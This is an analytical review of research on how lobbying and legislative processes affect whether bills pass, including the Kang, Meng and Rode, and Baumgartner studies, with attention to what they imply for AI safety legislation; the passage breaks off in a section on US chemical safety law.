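In Nay's data, a bill counts as a failure if it doesn't become law under its own number. H.R. 3200, the main House health bill of 2009, failed by that standard, even though three committees approved versions of it and much of the work on health reform went into it and similar bills.

Wilkerson and colleagues tried to follow the contents of bills instead. They split every version of every bill from the 2009–2010 Congress into sections, almost 120,000 in all, and searched for shared passages using an algorithm developed for comparing genetic sequences, which allows for small changes in wording. They also read 3,400 of the matches to work out how similar two passages had to be before they shared a policy, and to screen out boilerplate such as routine reporting requirements.

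Of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched parts of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law themselves. A Senate bill requiring employers to give nursing mothers breaks to express milk never left committee, but the act contains nearly the same text. Republicans sponsored about a quarter of the matching bills, although none of them voted for the act.

A match doesn't prove that one bill inspired another. Both might have copied an outside group's draft, or the copying might have gone the other way if the bill that became law had been public for months. The method can also miss ideas that have been reworded. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) uses generative AI for a related task, tracing how committee debates influence the text of bills.

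Bills increasingly become law inside other bills. The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* examines 30 years of legislation and finds that more bills are now enacted this way than on their own. This also distorts comparisons between the chambers. In Nay's data, 4.3% of House bills and 2.5% of Senate bills became law, but according to LegBranch, more Senate bills are enacted inside House bills than separately. One reason is that the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House.

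Sponsors of AI legislation may therefore benefit from introducing a bill that is unlikely to pass by itself, since a larger package might take up its text. The risk is that the package will include only the parts that are easiest to pass. A defence bill might, for example, include a duty to report incidents but omit the fines meant to enforce it.

### What the models leave out

The models by Nay, by Yano and colleagues, and by Eidelman and colleagues include no measure of lobbying or public attention. Some of the influence of lobbying and public attention may still show up indirectly. For example, if a campaign persuades more members to cosponsor a bill, the campaign's effect would appear in the models as an effect of cosponsorship.

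Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz studied 1,007 congressional bills in a paper in the Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Working Paper Series*. They used interest groups' public positions, along with cosponsorship and votes, to place each bill and the status quo on a political scale. Groups often take positions before any vote, so the method also works for many bills that die in committee. Moderate proposals advanced further than partisan ones, as the spatial model predicts. A strict AI law could still count as moderate in this sense if it had support from both parties.

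The models also don't measure how much of a bill survives. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 both reached the floor, so both would count as successes under Eidelman and colleagues' measure. A measure based on enactment would distinguish SB 53, which became law, from SB 1047, which was vetoed, but it still wouldn't show that SB 53 was narrower. The economist Karam Kang's research on energy lobbying avoids part of this problem by tracking individual policies across bills.

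## What lobbying disclosures show about the effect of money

The models of bill passage leave out lobbying, even though US federal law has required most lobbyists to report on their work since 1995. Economists have used these reports to estimate how much lobbying changes a proposal's chances, and their estimates range from 0.05 to 13 percentage points. The reports have large gaps, so each estimate depends on the researchers' assumptions about what is missing.

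### What lobbyists must report

A lobbying disclosure is a legally required report of who paid for lobbying, how much, and on which subjects or bills. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbying firms report what each client paid them, while companies and other groups that employ their own lobbyists report what they spent. According to *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015), filers also list their lobbyists, any official posts those lobbyists have held, the specific issues and bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress or federal agencies they contacted. In 2007–2008, the period Kang studied, outside lobbyists had to file if they earned more than $5,000 in a filing period, and organisations had to file if they spent more than $20,000 on their own lobbying. A 2007 law replaced half-yearly reports with quarterly ones.

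Filers report one total for the period, with no breakdown by bill, and don't have to say whether the client wanted a bill to pass. If a company reports $400,000 for a quarter and lists an AI safety bill, a tax credit, a defence contract and a trade rule, it may have spent $390,000 on the AI bill or $4,000, and it may have supported the bill, opposed it or wanted one clause changed.

Lobbying reports leave out some work because the law covers only communication with officials on a client's behalf. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, an AI defence company that works with the firm Forbes Tate on its messaging. Forbes Tate hasn't registered as a lobbyist for TurbineOne, so neither discloses the fees.

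### State records that show who is for and against

Some states require lobbying disclosures to include a position on bills. Reinvent Albany's *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026) lists Montana, Colorado, Nebraska, Wisconsin and Idaho, and mentions a New York bill that would add the same requirement. In Colorado, clients report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill. The "amending" category is especially useful for studying how bills narrow because it identifies the organisations that wanted different text.

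Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) gathered about 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures for *CHORUS*, some from as early as 1997. The positions come from lobbying records in eight states and, in the other nine, from committee hearings, where staff usually note who testified and on which side. Anyone can search the data by bill or organisation on a website from the Institute at Brown for Environment and Society (2024).

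With this many positions, researchers can identify coalitions from what organisations do instead of assuming that everyone in an industry agrees. Hall and colleagues statistically group organisations that tend to support and oppose the same bills, and bills that attract the same supporters and opponents. The resulting coalitions often match industries, with important exceptions. The same approach could test whether a bill is more likely to pass when it splits an industry, as the theories of Olson and Wilson suggest.

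The data have weaknesses for this purpose. Lobbyists recorded a neutral position 67% of the time in Iowa and 58% in Colorado. Hall and colleagues suggest that some of these lobbyists' clients were negotiating over wording and others were hiding their real view. The numerical version also counts "support with amendments" as plain support, so a researcher studying how bills are narrowed would need the original entries. The data cover 17 states but not California or New York, so they exclude the best-known state laws on frontier AI.

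For Congress, the closest equivalent is a collection of about 130,000 public positions on bills from 2005 to 2018, compiled by the transparency organisation MapLight. *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) cautions that the collection's coverage depends partly on how MapLight did its research.

### Energy lobbying in 2007 and 2008

Kang tried to estimate the effect of lobbying on every energy policy that members of Congress proposed over two years, apart from those in spending bills. Kang counted policies instead of bills, and so could follow the extension of a solar tax credit from a failed energy bill into the 2008 rescue of the financial industry. By comparing the wording of bill sections, Kang found 538 policies in 445 bills. Forty-five of the policies became law, but only five of the bills did.

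Kang counts proposals as one policy if they address the same issue and affect the industry in the same direction, so the method doesn't measure whether a proposal was narrowed before it passed. If a bill proposed a three-year tax credit and Congress passed a one-year credit, the policy would count as enacted.

Kang then sorted the largest energy companies and trade associations into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. Policies that all four lobbied on became law 23% of the time, compared with 0.6% for policies that fewer than four lobbied on. None of the 78 policies that all four ignored became law.

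Lobbyists choose where to work, and they have good reason to choose proposals that already look likely to move, so this doesn't establish that lobbying is extremely powerful. Policies with lobbying on both sides also passed more often than those with lobbying only in favour (14% compared with 8%). This is probably because policies with a real chance of passing attracted both sides, rather than because opposition helped them.

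To separate the effect of lobbying from this selection, Kang built a model in which each policy has some chance of passing without any lobbying. Each coalition decides whether to lobby on it and how much to spend. The policy's final chance is

p = (π + F) / (1 + F + A)

where π is the starting chance, F is the effect of supporters' spending and A is the effect of opponents' spending. Both effects grow more slowly than the spending itself. With Kang's estimates, a coalition that doubles its spending increases its effect by only about 22%.

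Nobody discloses spending per policy, so Kang assumed that each coalition spends on a policy until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. Kang's estimates are the ones that best fit the records of which policies passed, which coalitions lobbied on them, and how much each coalition spent in total.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. The change was this small mainly because even large sums have very little effect. An opposing coalition acting alone would have to spend at least $3 million to lower a policy's chance by 1.2 points. The two sides also offset each other, but Kang found that this cancelled only about 20% of the effect where both lobbied.

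### Why such a small effect can be profitable

If a policy would gain or cost a coalition $500 million, a one-percentage-point change in its chance of passing is worth $5 million on average. The table applies this calculation to Kang's estimates for a coalition that faces no rival lobbyists. They are upper limits because they assume that, without lobbying, a policy the coalition supports would certainly fail and a policy it opposes would certainly pass.

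| Spending | Supporter's effect | Value to supporter | Opponent's effect | Value to opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $85,000 | 0.40 points | $2 million |
| $3 million | 0.05 points | $250,000 | 1.19 points | $6 million |

An opponent who spends $3 million avoids $6 million in losses, a profit of 100%. A supporter would lose money on a $3 million campaign but could profit from a $66,000 one. This fits the modest sums the coalitions seem to have spent. The coal coalition, for example, averaged about $290,000 per policy it lobbied on. Kang estimates an average return of 137–152% across the four coalitions.

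That return depends heavily on the model. It assumes that a lone coalition spends until the last dollar only just pays for itself, and that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, so the earlier dollars must make a profit. With Kang's estimates, the total gain is roughly 3.5 times the spending, whatever the policy is worth, before allowing for fixed costs and rivals' reactions. Kang offers some outside evidence that the estimated policy values are realistic. Twenty-seven of the policies authorised specific sums of public money, mostly for renewable energy, and these averaged $736 million, compared with the model's estimate that a directly relevant policy was worth $770 million to the renewables coalition.

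The advantage of opponents over supporters is less certain. The margin of error on the 1.19-point figure runs from slightly below zero to about 2.5 points, and the advantage disappears when Kang uses a different formula for the chance of enactment.

Kang also followed the 493 policies that failed for another four years. Members of Congress reintroduced 170 of them, but only two became law. Both aimed to prevent oil spills and passed in 2010 after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, even though only opposing coalitions had lobbied on them in 2007–2008. This supports Kingdon's view that a focusing event can rescue a stalled proposal. The low success rate is less encouraging for sponsors who plan to try again if their bill fails. But energy policy in those years may be a poor guide to AI, where the technology and public attention to it change much faster.

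The study's biggest gap is that it starts when a member introduces a bill. If a company persuades a senator to drop a clause from a draft, or not to write the bill at all, the policy isn't in the data and the company's influence counts as zero. Kang therefore warns against concluding that a ban on lobbying would leave policy much the same.

### A climate bill, share prices and a betting market

The larger estimate comes from the Waxman–Markey bill of 2009, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it, but it failed in the Senate. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* reports that companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all federal lobbying spending in 2009–2010. Companies don't have to disclose how much they spend on each bill, so that total is itself an estimate.

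*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019) used prices from Intrade, rather than companies' own statements, to identify which companies stood to gain or lose from climate policy. On Intrade, an online exchange, people could bet on whether the US would set up an emissions trading system by the end of 2010. If a contract that paid $1 cost 40 cents, bettors collectively put the chance at around 40%.

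They compared changes in these odds with changes in share prices. Suppose that, over many days, a company's shares do 1% worse than the rest of the market would suggest for every ten-point rise in the odds. Investors then seem to expect the law to cut the company's value by about 10%. A company whose shares tend to rise with the odds is expected to gain from the law.

Meng and Rode compared these expected gains and losses with lobbying budgets. Companies that expected to gain or lose more spent more. The expected winners included General Electric, which spent $53.7 million, and the expected losers included FedEx, which spent $35.8 million, according to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*.

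Finally, they used a model of competing lobbyists to estimate how much each side's spending had changed the bill's chances. The losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from the research institute where Rode worked, reports that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, even though the winners outspent the losers. Meng and Rode multiplied this 13-point drop by the $467 billion in climate damage that the law was estimated to prevent, which gave an expected cost of about $60 billion.

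Even if these figures are right, lobbying wasn't the main reason the bill failed. It would have had a 45% chance of failing anyway.

### How far to trust the 13 points

The betting market was small, with 143 traders and $190,000 in total trades, according to an earlier paper that used the same contract, *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost* (Meng 2016). The contract covered any national emissions trading system and didn't name Waxman–Markey, though Meng gives evidence that traders were mainly reacting to that bill. A price equals the average trader's belief only under certain conditions, such as when richer traders don't hold systematically different views. Meng tested for bias from thin trading in the earlier paper, but a market this small is still a weak basis for measuring a national bill's prospects. The average price in that paper's sample was 24 cents, so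 the 42% isn't simply the market's average forecast.

Because the study relies on share prices, it covers only listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of the lobbying spending, and leaves out private firms and advocacy groups. Meng and Rode also couldn't fully separate the effect of lobbying on the bill from that of other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy.

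A company's expected gain also doesn't reveal what its lobbyists asked for. A company that would gain from a bill might still lobby to weaken it or to secure a larger share of the benefits. If some expected winners did this, their spending could be mistaken for ineffective support, making losers seem better at lobbying than they were. In *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019), Meng and Rode suggested other explanations for the losers' apparent advantage. Losers may have organised better, gathered better information or lobbied on related issues. Meng and Rode said their data couldn't show which explanation was right.

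Meng and Rode also used their model to test a different version of the bill. The original already promised free permits to some companies, and they found that targeting these permits more carefully could have weakened the opposition and improved the bill's chances. This result comes from a simulation, but Meng's 2016 paper provides evidence that the permits mattered to investors. It compared manufacturers in industries just above and just below the energy-use cutoff for free permits. Investors expected the law to leave those above the cutoff 7 to 9 percentage points better off relative to those below it.

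Sponsors of AI safety bills have less to offer opponents than sponsors of emissions trading bills do. An emissions trading law creates permits worth billions of dollars, which legislators can give to opponents without raising the cap on emissions. A safety law creates nothing similar, so its sponsors usually have to offer exemptions, delays or weaker penalties, all of which narrow the bill.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

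Meng and Rode's estimate is about 240 times larger than Kang's average. Much of the difference arises because Kang averaged over hundreds of mostly obscure policies, while Meng and Rode chose the most heavily lobbied proposal in years. Opponents can also lower a bill's chance of passing by more when it starts at 55% than when it starts at 2%. And in nearly half of the cases with lobbying in Kang's study, only supporters lobbied, which has very little effect in the model.

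Suppose opponents spent half of the $700 million on a bill that started with a 55% chance. Under Kang's formula, a single coalition spending that much would lower the bill's chance by about 2.5 points, while four coalitions splitting the money equally would lower it by about 6, because each coalition's first dollars have the most effect. These sums are far larger than the ones Kang studied, so the results are only illustrative, but they suggest that the scale of spending and the number of opponents could explain a good part of the gap.

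When Kang repeated the study with whole bills instead of policies, the average estimated effect of lobbying rose from 0.05 to 0.14 points. Kang attributes such differences to bias in bill-level studies, which ignore lobbying on related bills and how provisions move between bills.

Neither figure applies directly to AI. A bill that would impose large costs on several well-funded companies and has a real chance of passing is more like Waxman–Markey than Kang's typical policy. The effect of lobbying on such a bill is therefore probably well above 0.05 points, but one climate bill isn't enough evidence to say that the effect would be anywhere near 13.

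### Lobbying after a bill becomes law

Both studies stop at enactment, but lobbying often continues after it. In *Three Essays on Lobbying*, the political scientist Hye Young You (2014) analysed more than 630,000 federal reports and found that almost half of the lobbying on specific bills from 1998 to 2012 took place after they had become law. You's poster on the research, *Ex Post Lobbying*, specifies that the data cover bills that passed. The share for all bills would be lower, because most bills never become law.

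Hye Young You argues that companies lobby after a law passes because many laws are vague and leave agencies to write the detailed rules. A company can then seek benefits for itself without having paid for the earlier campaign. Before passage, the largest firms and trade associations bear most of the lobbying costs, as Olson's theory would predict.

A sponsor who wins votes by leaving a duty vague may therefore only postpone the dispute over it. If a bill requires "appropriate" testing of AI models and an agency must define the word, developers have a second chance to narrow the requirement, when the public is paying less attention. You's finding also means that researchers who add up all the reports mentioning a law, without checking the dates, may count a great deal of lobbying that couldn't have affected its passage.

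Public comments on proposed federal rules provide another record of this later stage, alongside lobbying reports. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses included less evidence than others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, at least through public comments. The researchers didn't test whether the comments changed any rules.

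### How much lobbying there is on AI

Lobbying on AI has grown quickly by every available count, though each counts something different. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, counted lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026, *Generative Influence*). Bloomberg Government added up the income of outside lobbying firms. Issue One, a political reform group, added up the total lobbying budgets of 11 technology companies (Munis 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*).

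| Source | Period | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanglis and O’Grady | 2025 | 3,570 lobbyists, 26% of the federal total | Everyone who reported lobbying on AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once |
| Bloomberg Government | 2025 | Almost $130 million | Outside firms' income from filings with AI-related keywords, including money for other issues in the same filing; no in-house lobbying |
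| Munis, citing Issue One | January–March 2026 | $20 million | All federal lobbying by 11 companies, on any subject |

The number of lobbyists in Tanglis and O'Grady's count rose by 168% between 2022 and 2025, and the number of clients more than tripled to 1,024. Many of these clients don't develop frontier AI. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 of the lobbyists, more than Amazon, and Walmart had 28. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year of work on tax counts as much as one who worked only on AI. The count also leaves out anyone who lobbied on data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure" in their disclosures.

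Bloomberg Government's keywords include "big data", "robotics" and "internet of things", so its total probably covers a lot of work unrelated to AI safety. But it omits the companies' own lobbying staff, who may do much of the work on safety bills. Issue One's figures include in-house lobbying but don't isolate AI, and are more useful for following a single company over time. Anthropic's federal lobbying rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1.02 million. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, about $900,000 less than a year earlier.

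These figures don't show how much influence the lobbying had. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their data show only that lobbying grew while Congress passed no major AI regulation. The growth may have helped to block bills, but it may also have been a response to them, or to government contracts and subsidies for data centres. Such patterns can be misleading. In Kang's raw figures, for example, the policies with the most lobbying, including lobbying against them, were the most likely to pass.

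A company with a small lobbying budget may still have influence. If a policy is worth $500 million to Anthropic, its $1.56 million in lobbying would pay for itself by raising the policy's chances of passing by about 0.3 percentage points. No one could detect a change that small from the outcome of a single bill.

Meng and Rode's method would be hard to apply to recent AI bills. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Newsom decided on SB 1047 and SB 53, and a state safety law's effect on a company as large as Alphabet would be too small to distinguish from daily movements in its share price.

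The federal totals also exclude lobbying in the states, where most legislative action on frontier AI has taken place, and they combine spending by companies that want different things. In Illinois in 2026, according to Munis, OpenAI supported a bill that would shield frontier developers from liability for some extreme disasters, while Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A combined figure for the two companies' spending there would look like the budget of a single industry lobby, even though they spent some of it on opposing goals.

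## A study that followed 98 lobbying issues for four years

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examines what lobbyists wanted on a random sample of 98 federal issues and whether they got it. Spending records don't show either, so the five political scientists interviewed 315 lobbyists and officials in Washington between 1999 and 2002, then followed each issue for about four years.

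### How they chose the issues and scored the results

Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists are working on, so the team began with the 5,907 organisations that had filed federal lobbying reports for 1996. They sampled organisations in proportion to the number of issues each had reported, then asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had worked on most recently. An organisation with 56 issues was 56 times as likely to be sampled as an organisation with one, but each of its issues had only about a one-in-56 chance of being the most recent. These two effects cancel out, so an issue's chance of selection depended on how many organisations were working on it.

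The researchers approached 173 lobbyists, and 98 agreed to take part. A lobbyist who wanted to keep something quiet could have named a different issue, so the sample may miss some of the most discreet work. But it includes many obscure issues, such as a dispute over the definitions of "boat" and "ship" in a workers' compensation law. Twelve of the 98 issues had no newspaper coverage, and only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber.

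Baumgartner and colleagues defined a "side" as everyone seeking the same outcome on an issue, whether or not they worked together. They found 214 sides across the 98 issues. Sixteen issues had only one side and 60 had two, usually one that wanted a change and one that didn't. About 40% of the 2,221 advocates they identified were government officials, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists mostly help people who already agree with them.

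The researchers scored each side at the end of the two-year Congress in which they first studied the issue, and again two years later. A side scored 2 if it got everything it wanted, 1 if it got part of it and 0 if it got nothing, so a side defending the status quo scored 2 if nothing changed.

### Most issues didn't change

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
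| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Baumgartner and colleagues are often quoted as finding that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. That figure comes from the 58 issues on which policy stayed the same, and lobbyists defending existing policy succeeded on those issues.

Policy changed on 41% of the issues, about ten times the share of bills in Congress that become law. But members of Congress introduced an average of nine bills per issue, and the researchers also counted changes made outside Congress. For example, after Congress dropped a provision to let manufacturers make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders, President Clinton introduced it by executive order. The sample also included only issues that lobbyists thought were worth their time.

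The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, replied that a longer study might have found a success rate above 50%. One of the failures, a campaign by phone companies and consumer groups to abolish a 3% telephone tax dating from the Spanish–American War, supports this. Nobody organised against them, and the House passed their bill in 2000 with only two votes against. The Senate put it off because its leaders had other priorities, and by the next Congress the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) reports that six years after the House vote, courts ruled that the tax couldn't apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them, and the government stopped collecting much of it.

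When policy did change, the change was significant twice as often as it was modest. This is compatible with the idea that bills usually narrow before they pass, because Baumgartner and colleagues mainly compared the new policy with the old one, and a bill can lose half its provisions and still change policy a great deal. They do report that advocates of the significant changes tended to get most or all of what they wanted. However, lobbying on two-thirds of the issues had started at least two years before the study reached them, so some advocates may have scaled back their goals before they were interviewed.

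### The richer side won about half the time

The researchers compared the sides on each issue to see whether the one with more of a given resource got the outcome it wanted.

| Resource | How often the side with more of it won | Issues compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies | 56% | 55 |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
| Finances of associations | 55% | 64 |
| Members | 53% | 64 |
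| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Finances of businesses | 48% | 37 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level government allies | 45% | 31 |

None of these results is statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. They can safely rule out 80%, but with 64 issues the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so their data are consistent with a true figure of 60% for lobbying spending.

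Baumgartner and colleagues also measured how closely each side's total resources correlated with its success. The correlations for money, members and former officials ranged from −0.04 to 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even the highest accounts for less than 2% of the variation in success (0.13 squared). They estimated that resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

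Resources mattered more when the researchers measured each side's resources minus its opponents' and controlled for other influences. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on this measure raised defenders' chance of keeping the status quo for two years from 76% to 94%. For challengers, it raised the chance of winning at least a modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the advantage was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers. Resources may therefore be more useful for delaying a law than for preventing it, though a two-year delay matters more for a fast-moving technology than for a slower-moving issue such as a telephone tax.

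A resource advantage can be valuable and still explain little overall if few sides have one, and only 19 issues had a large gap in resources. Defenders with a large advantage kept the status quo on six of seven issues. Challengers with a large advantage won a change on five of twelve, about the same rate as on all the issues with organised groups on both sides (32 of 80).

### Allies in government

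The number of mid-level allies, meaning committee leaders and senior department officials, was the only resource with a significant positive correlation with a side's success. The correlation was between 0.15 and 0.18 on three of the four measures. Rank-and-file allies had a weak negative correlation on one measure, and high-level allies, such as party leaders and White House officials, had no significant correlation.

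This is weak evidence that having a committee chair as an ally helps. In the fuller models, the link between having mid-level allies and winning was only borderline significant for defenders and disappeared for challengers. Officials may also prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win.

The evidence on the president's administration is stronger. A typical side defending the status quo had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration wasn't pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. Eight of the twelve issues on which the administration pushed for change saw significant change within four years, compared with three of the eighteen on which it defended the status quo. Presidents presumably avoid some fights they expect to lose, which would make their influence look greater than it is, but the gap is large. It also fits the spatial model's prediction that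 winning over someone who can block a bill helps more than adding supporters.

Support from an administration may last only as long as the administration does. After the November 2000 election, the outgoing Clinton administration issued sweeping rules to protect workers in physically demanding jobs, which unions had sought for years. Business groups were furious, and the Republican Congress revoked the rules soon after George W. Bush took office, before they had taken effect. In its last year the Clinton administration also cut the sulphur allowed in petrol by 90%. Oil refiners fought that rule, but carmakers and environmental groups supported it, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but these are what we would expect from Olson's theory, because business united against the worker protection rules and split over the sulphur rule.

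Publicity was a poor predictor of policy change. The correlation between an issue's prominence and policy change was 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, and neither was statistically significant. Change was about as common on partisan issues as on others.

### Why money didn't predict the winner

Baumgartner and colleagues give three main explanations. One is that rich and poor groups often work together. The correlation between a group's resources and those of its allies was never higher than 0.31. In the telephone tax campaign, the phone companies paid for everything, while consumer and Mexican-American organisations gave it public credibility. Every group on a side gets the same result, so when a side includes both rich and poor groups, a single group's wealth can't predict much.

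The researchers attribute the richer *side's* failure to win more often, which mixed coalitions don't explain, to counter-mobilisation, in which a strong campaign brings out strong opponents. The two sides' resources were correlated, at 0.40 on issues where policy changed and 0.44 where it didn't. In the fight over permanent normal trade relations with China, for example, the opponents had the House Democrats' vote-counting operation. The supporters, who won, had the White House, three former presidents and much of big business.

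Their third explanation is that existing policy already reflects earlier victories. Banks, for example, had secured a student loan system in which they collected the fees and the government carried the risk, so they didn't need to win anything new. A study of attempted changes would record little success for the banks, even though their power had produced the policy.

Any sample based on what lobbyists are doing has the same problem. It leaves out groups that get what they want without lobbying, which *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) discusses. It also leaves out people who have no lobbyists. Baumgartner and colleagues found no campaigns to raise the minimum wage or expand unemployment benefits among their 98 issues.

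### Business does best when nobody opposes it

The same five researchers and Kathleen Marchetti later used the 98 issues to study business in particular, in *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015). They classified each side by the type of group that dominated it, counting unions as citizen interests. Business faced citizen interests on 23 issues. When opposed, business was less likely than citizen interests to achieve its goals.

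That result depends on the period. In a summary for the political science site Good Authority, four of the researchers explain that business did worse than citizen groups under Clinton but equally well after Bush's election. For example, business reversed its earlier defeats on the estate tax and a nuclear waste storage site. The result also depends on which citizen interests business faced. In the original study, business won nine of its eleven fights with unions, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

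Hojnacki and colleagues found that unopposed business interests were much more likely to achieve their goals than other unopposed advocates. But only nine issues had unopposed business interests, and those issues may have been easier to settle. One was about money for army helicopters, while an unopposed citizen campaign was for changes to the criminal justice system.

Frontier AI bills almost always have opponents, so the results for contested issues are more relevant to them. On contested issues, business usually wants to prevent a change, and the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) suggests that business's main advantage may be in preventing change. *When and why does business lose*, which covers 112 disputed issues in EU proposals from 2008 to 2010, also found that business often defended the status quo against the Commission, the Parliament and citizen groups.

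### Whose preferences predict policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page drew a more pessimistic conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed policy changes, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and measured the balance of powerful interest groups for and against it.

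Each of the three measures predicted policy by itself. In a model with all three, the coefficients were 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups, and 0.03 for middle-income people. The coefficient for middle-income people was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method could miss real influence by average citizens. Peter Enns (2015) argued that policy would follow average citizens' preferences about as well even if only the affluent had influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page answered that people don't have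 much power if they get what they want only because richer people want it too.

Gilens and Page's finding on interest groups seems to conflict with the 98-issue study, in which Baumgartner and colleagues found no link between a side's success and the number of powerful lobbies supporting it. Both teams used *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most powerful lobbies, but Baumgartner and colleagues counted only a side's own powerful allies, while Gilens and Page compared supporters with opponents. Gilens and Page also studied proposals prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, and groups may have backed some of them because they were already likely to pass.

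In both studies, policy tended to stay as it was. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public supported became policy less than half the time. Sponsors of an AI bill therefore can't count on favourable polls to get it passed.

### How far the sample applies to a sweeping AI bill

Very few of the 98 issues resembled a major bill on a new technology. Only seven were in the highest category of prominence. Policy changed significantly on four of those, including the Medicare drug benefit and the No Child Left Behind education law, but three of the four were major presidential initiatives. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often sweeping bills pass, let alone those without the president's support.

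Lobbying is also concentrated on a few issues. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) found that the median issue involved 15 interest groups, while the top 5% of issues accounted for more than 45% of all lobbying. Over a thousand clients reported lobbying on AI and related subjects in 2025, so a sweeping federal AI bill would probably belong in that top 5%. On such issues, lobbying by one side should draw a strong response from the other, which makes a large and lasting gap in resources less likely but doesn't rule one out.

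The sample is also old and entirely federal. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the same 98 issues to examine whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground on citizen groups, but its abstract reports no results. Even a full update would provide little evidence about state legislatures, where a governor takes the place of the president and many more bills pass.

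The explanation based on earlier lobbying victories fits AI least well. Most of the 98 issues concerned programmes that lobbyists had fought over for years, so money had already shaped the policy before the study began. Frontier AI had few laws of its own when the first major bills appeared. Greater resources could therefore matter more in these early fights than in the typical Washington dispute, because the winners will have the status quo on their side in the next round.

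## Chemical safety law: the US Toxic Substances Control Act and Europe's REACH

Whoever shapes the first law on a subject may keep the advantage for decades. Before 1976 the US had laws on pesticides, drugs, food additives and pollution, but no general law on industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) became that law, on terms the chemical industry could accept, and Congress did not change its core provisions for 40 years. Like TSCA, EU law at first exempted chemicals already on sale from most testing. The EU ended that exemption in 2006 with REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals).

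### From a 1970 draft to the act of 1976

The US bill lost its most ambitious provision before it reached Congress. In December 1970, staff at the Council on Environmental Quality, which advised President Nixon, circulated a draft to other agencies that would have required companies to show that a new chemical met government test standards before they could sell it. Industry disliked this requirement, and lawyers at the Commerce Department removed it before Nixon sent the bill to Congress in February 1971 (Creager, *To Test or Not to Test*, 2021).

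In 1972 the Senate restored part of the requirement, voting to make manufacturers submit test results on new chemicals at least 90 days before production. The House passed a bill that required this only for chemicals the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already listed as likely dangers. Companies develop new products in secret, so the EPA would rarely have known what to list. The session ended before the chambers could settle their differences. Both passed bills again in 1973, but their negotiators failed for over a year to agree on one text.

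*The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a law-journal history from the following year, records what each group asked for:

- The Manufacturing Chemists Association, the main trade group, accepted that some new powers were necessary. It wanted screening only for listed chemicals, hearings with cross-examination before the EPA made rules, and federal rules that overrode state ones.
- Environmental groups wanted the EPA to approve every new chemical, manufacturers to carry the burden of proof, and states to be free to set stricter rules.
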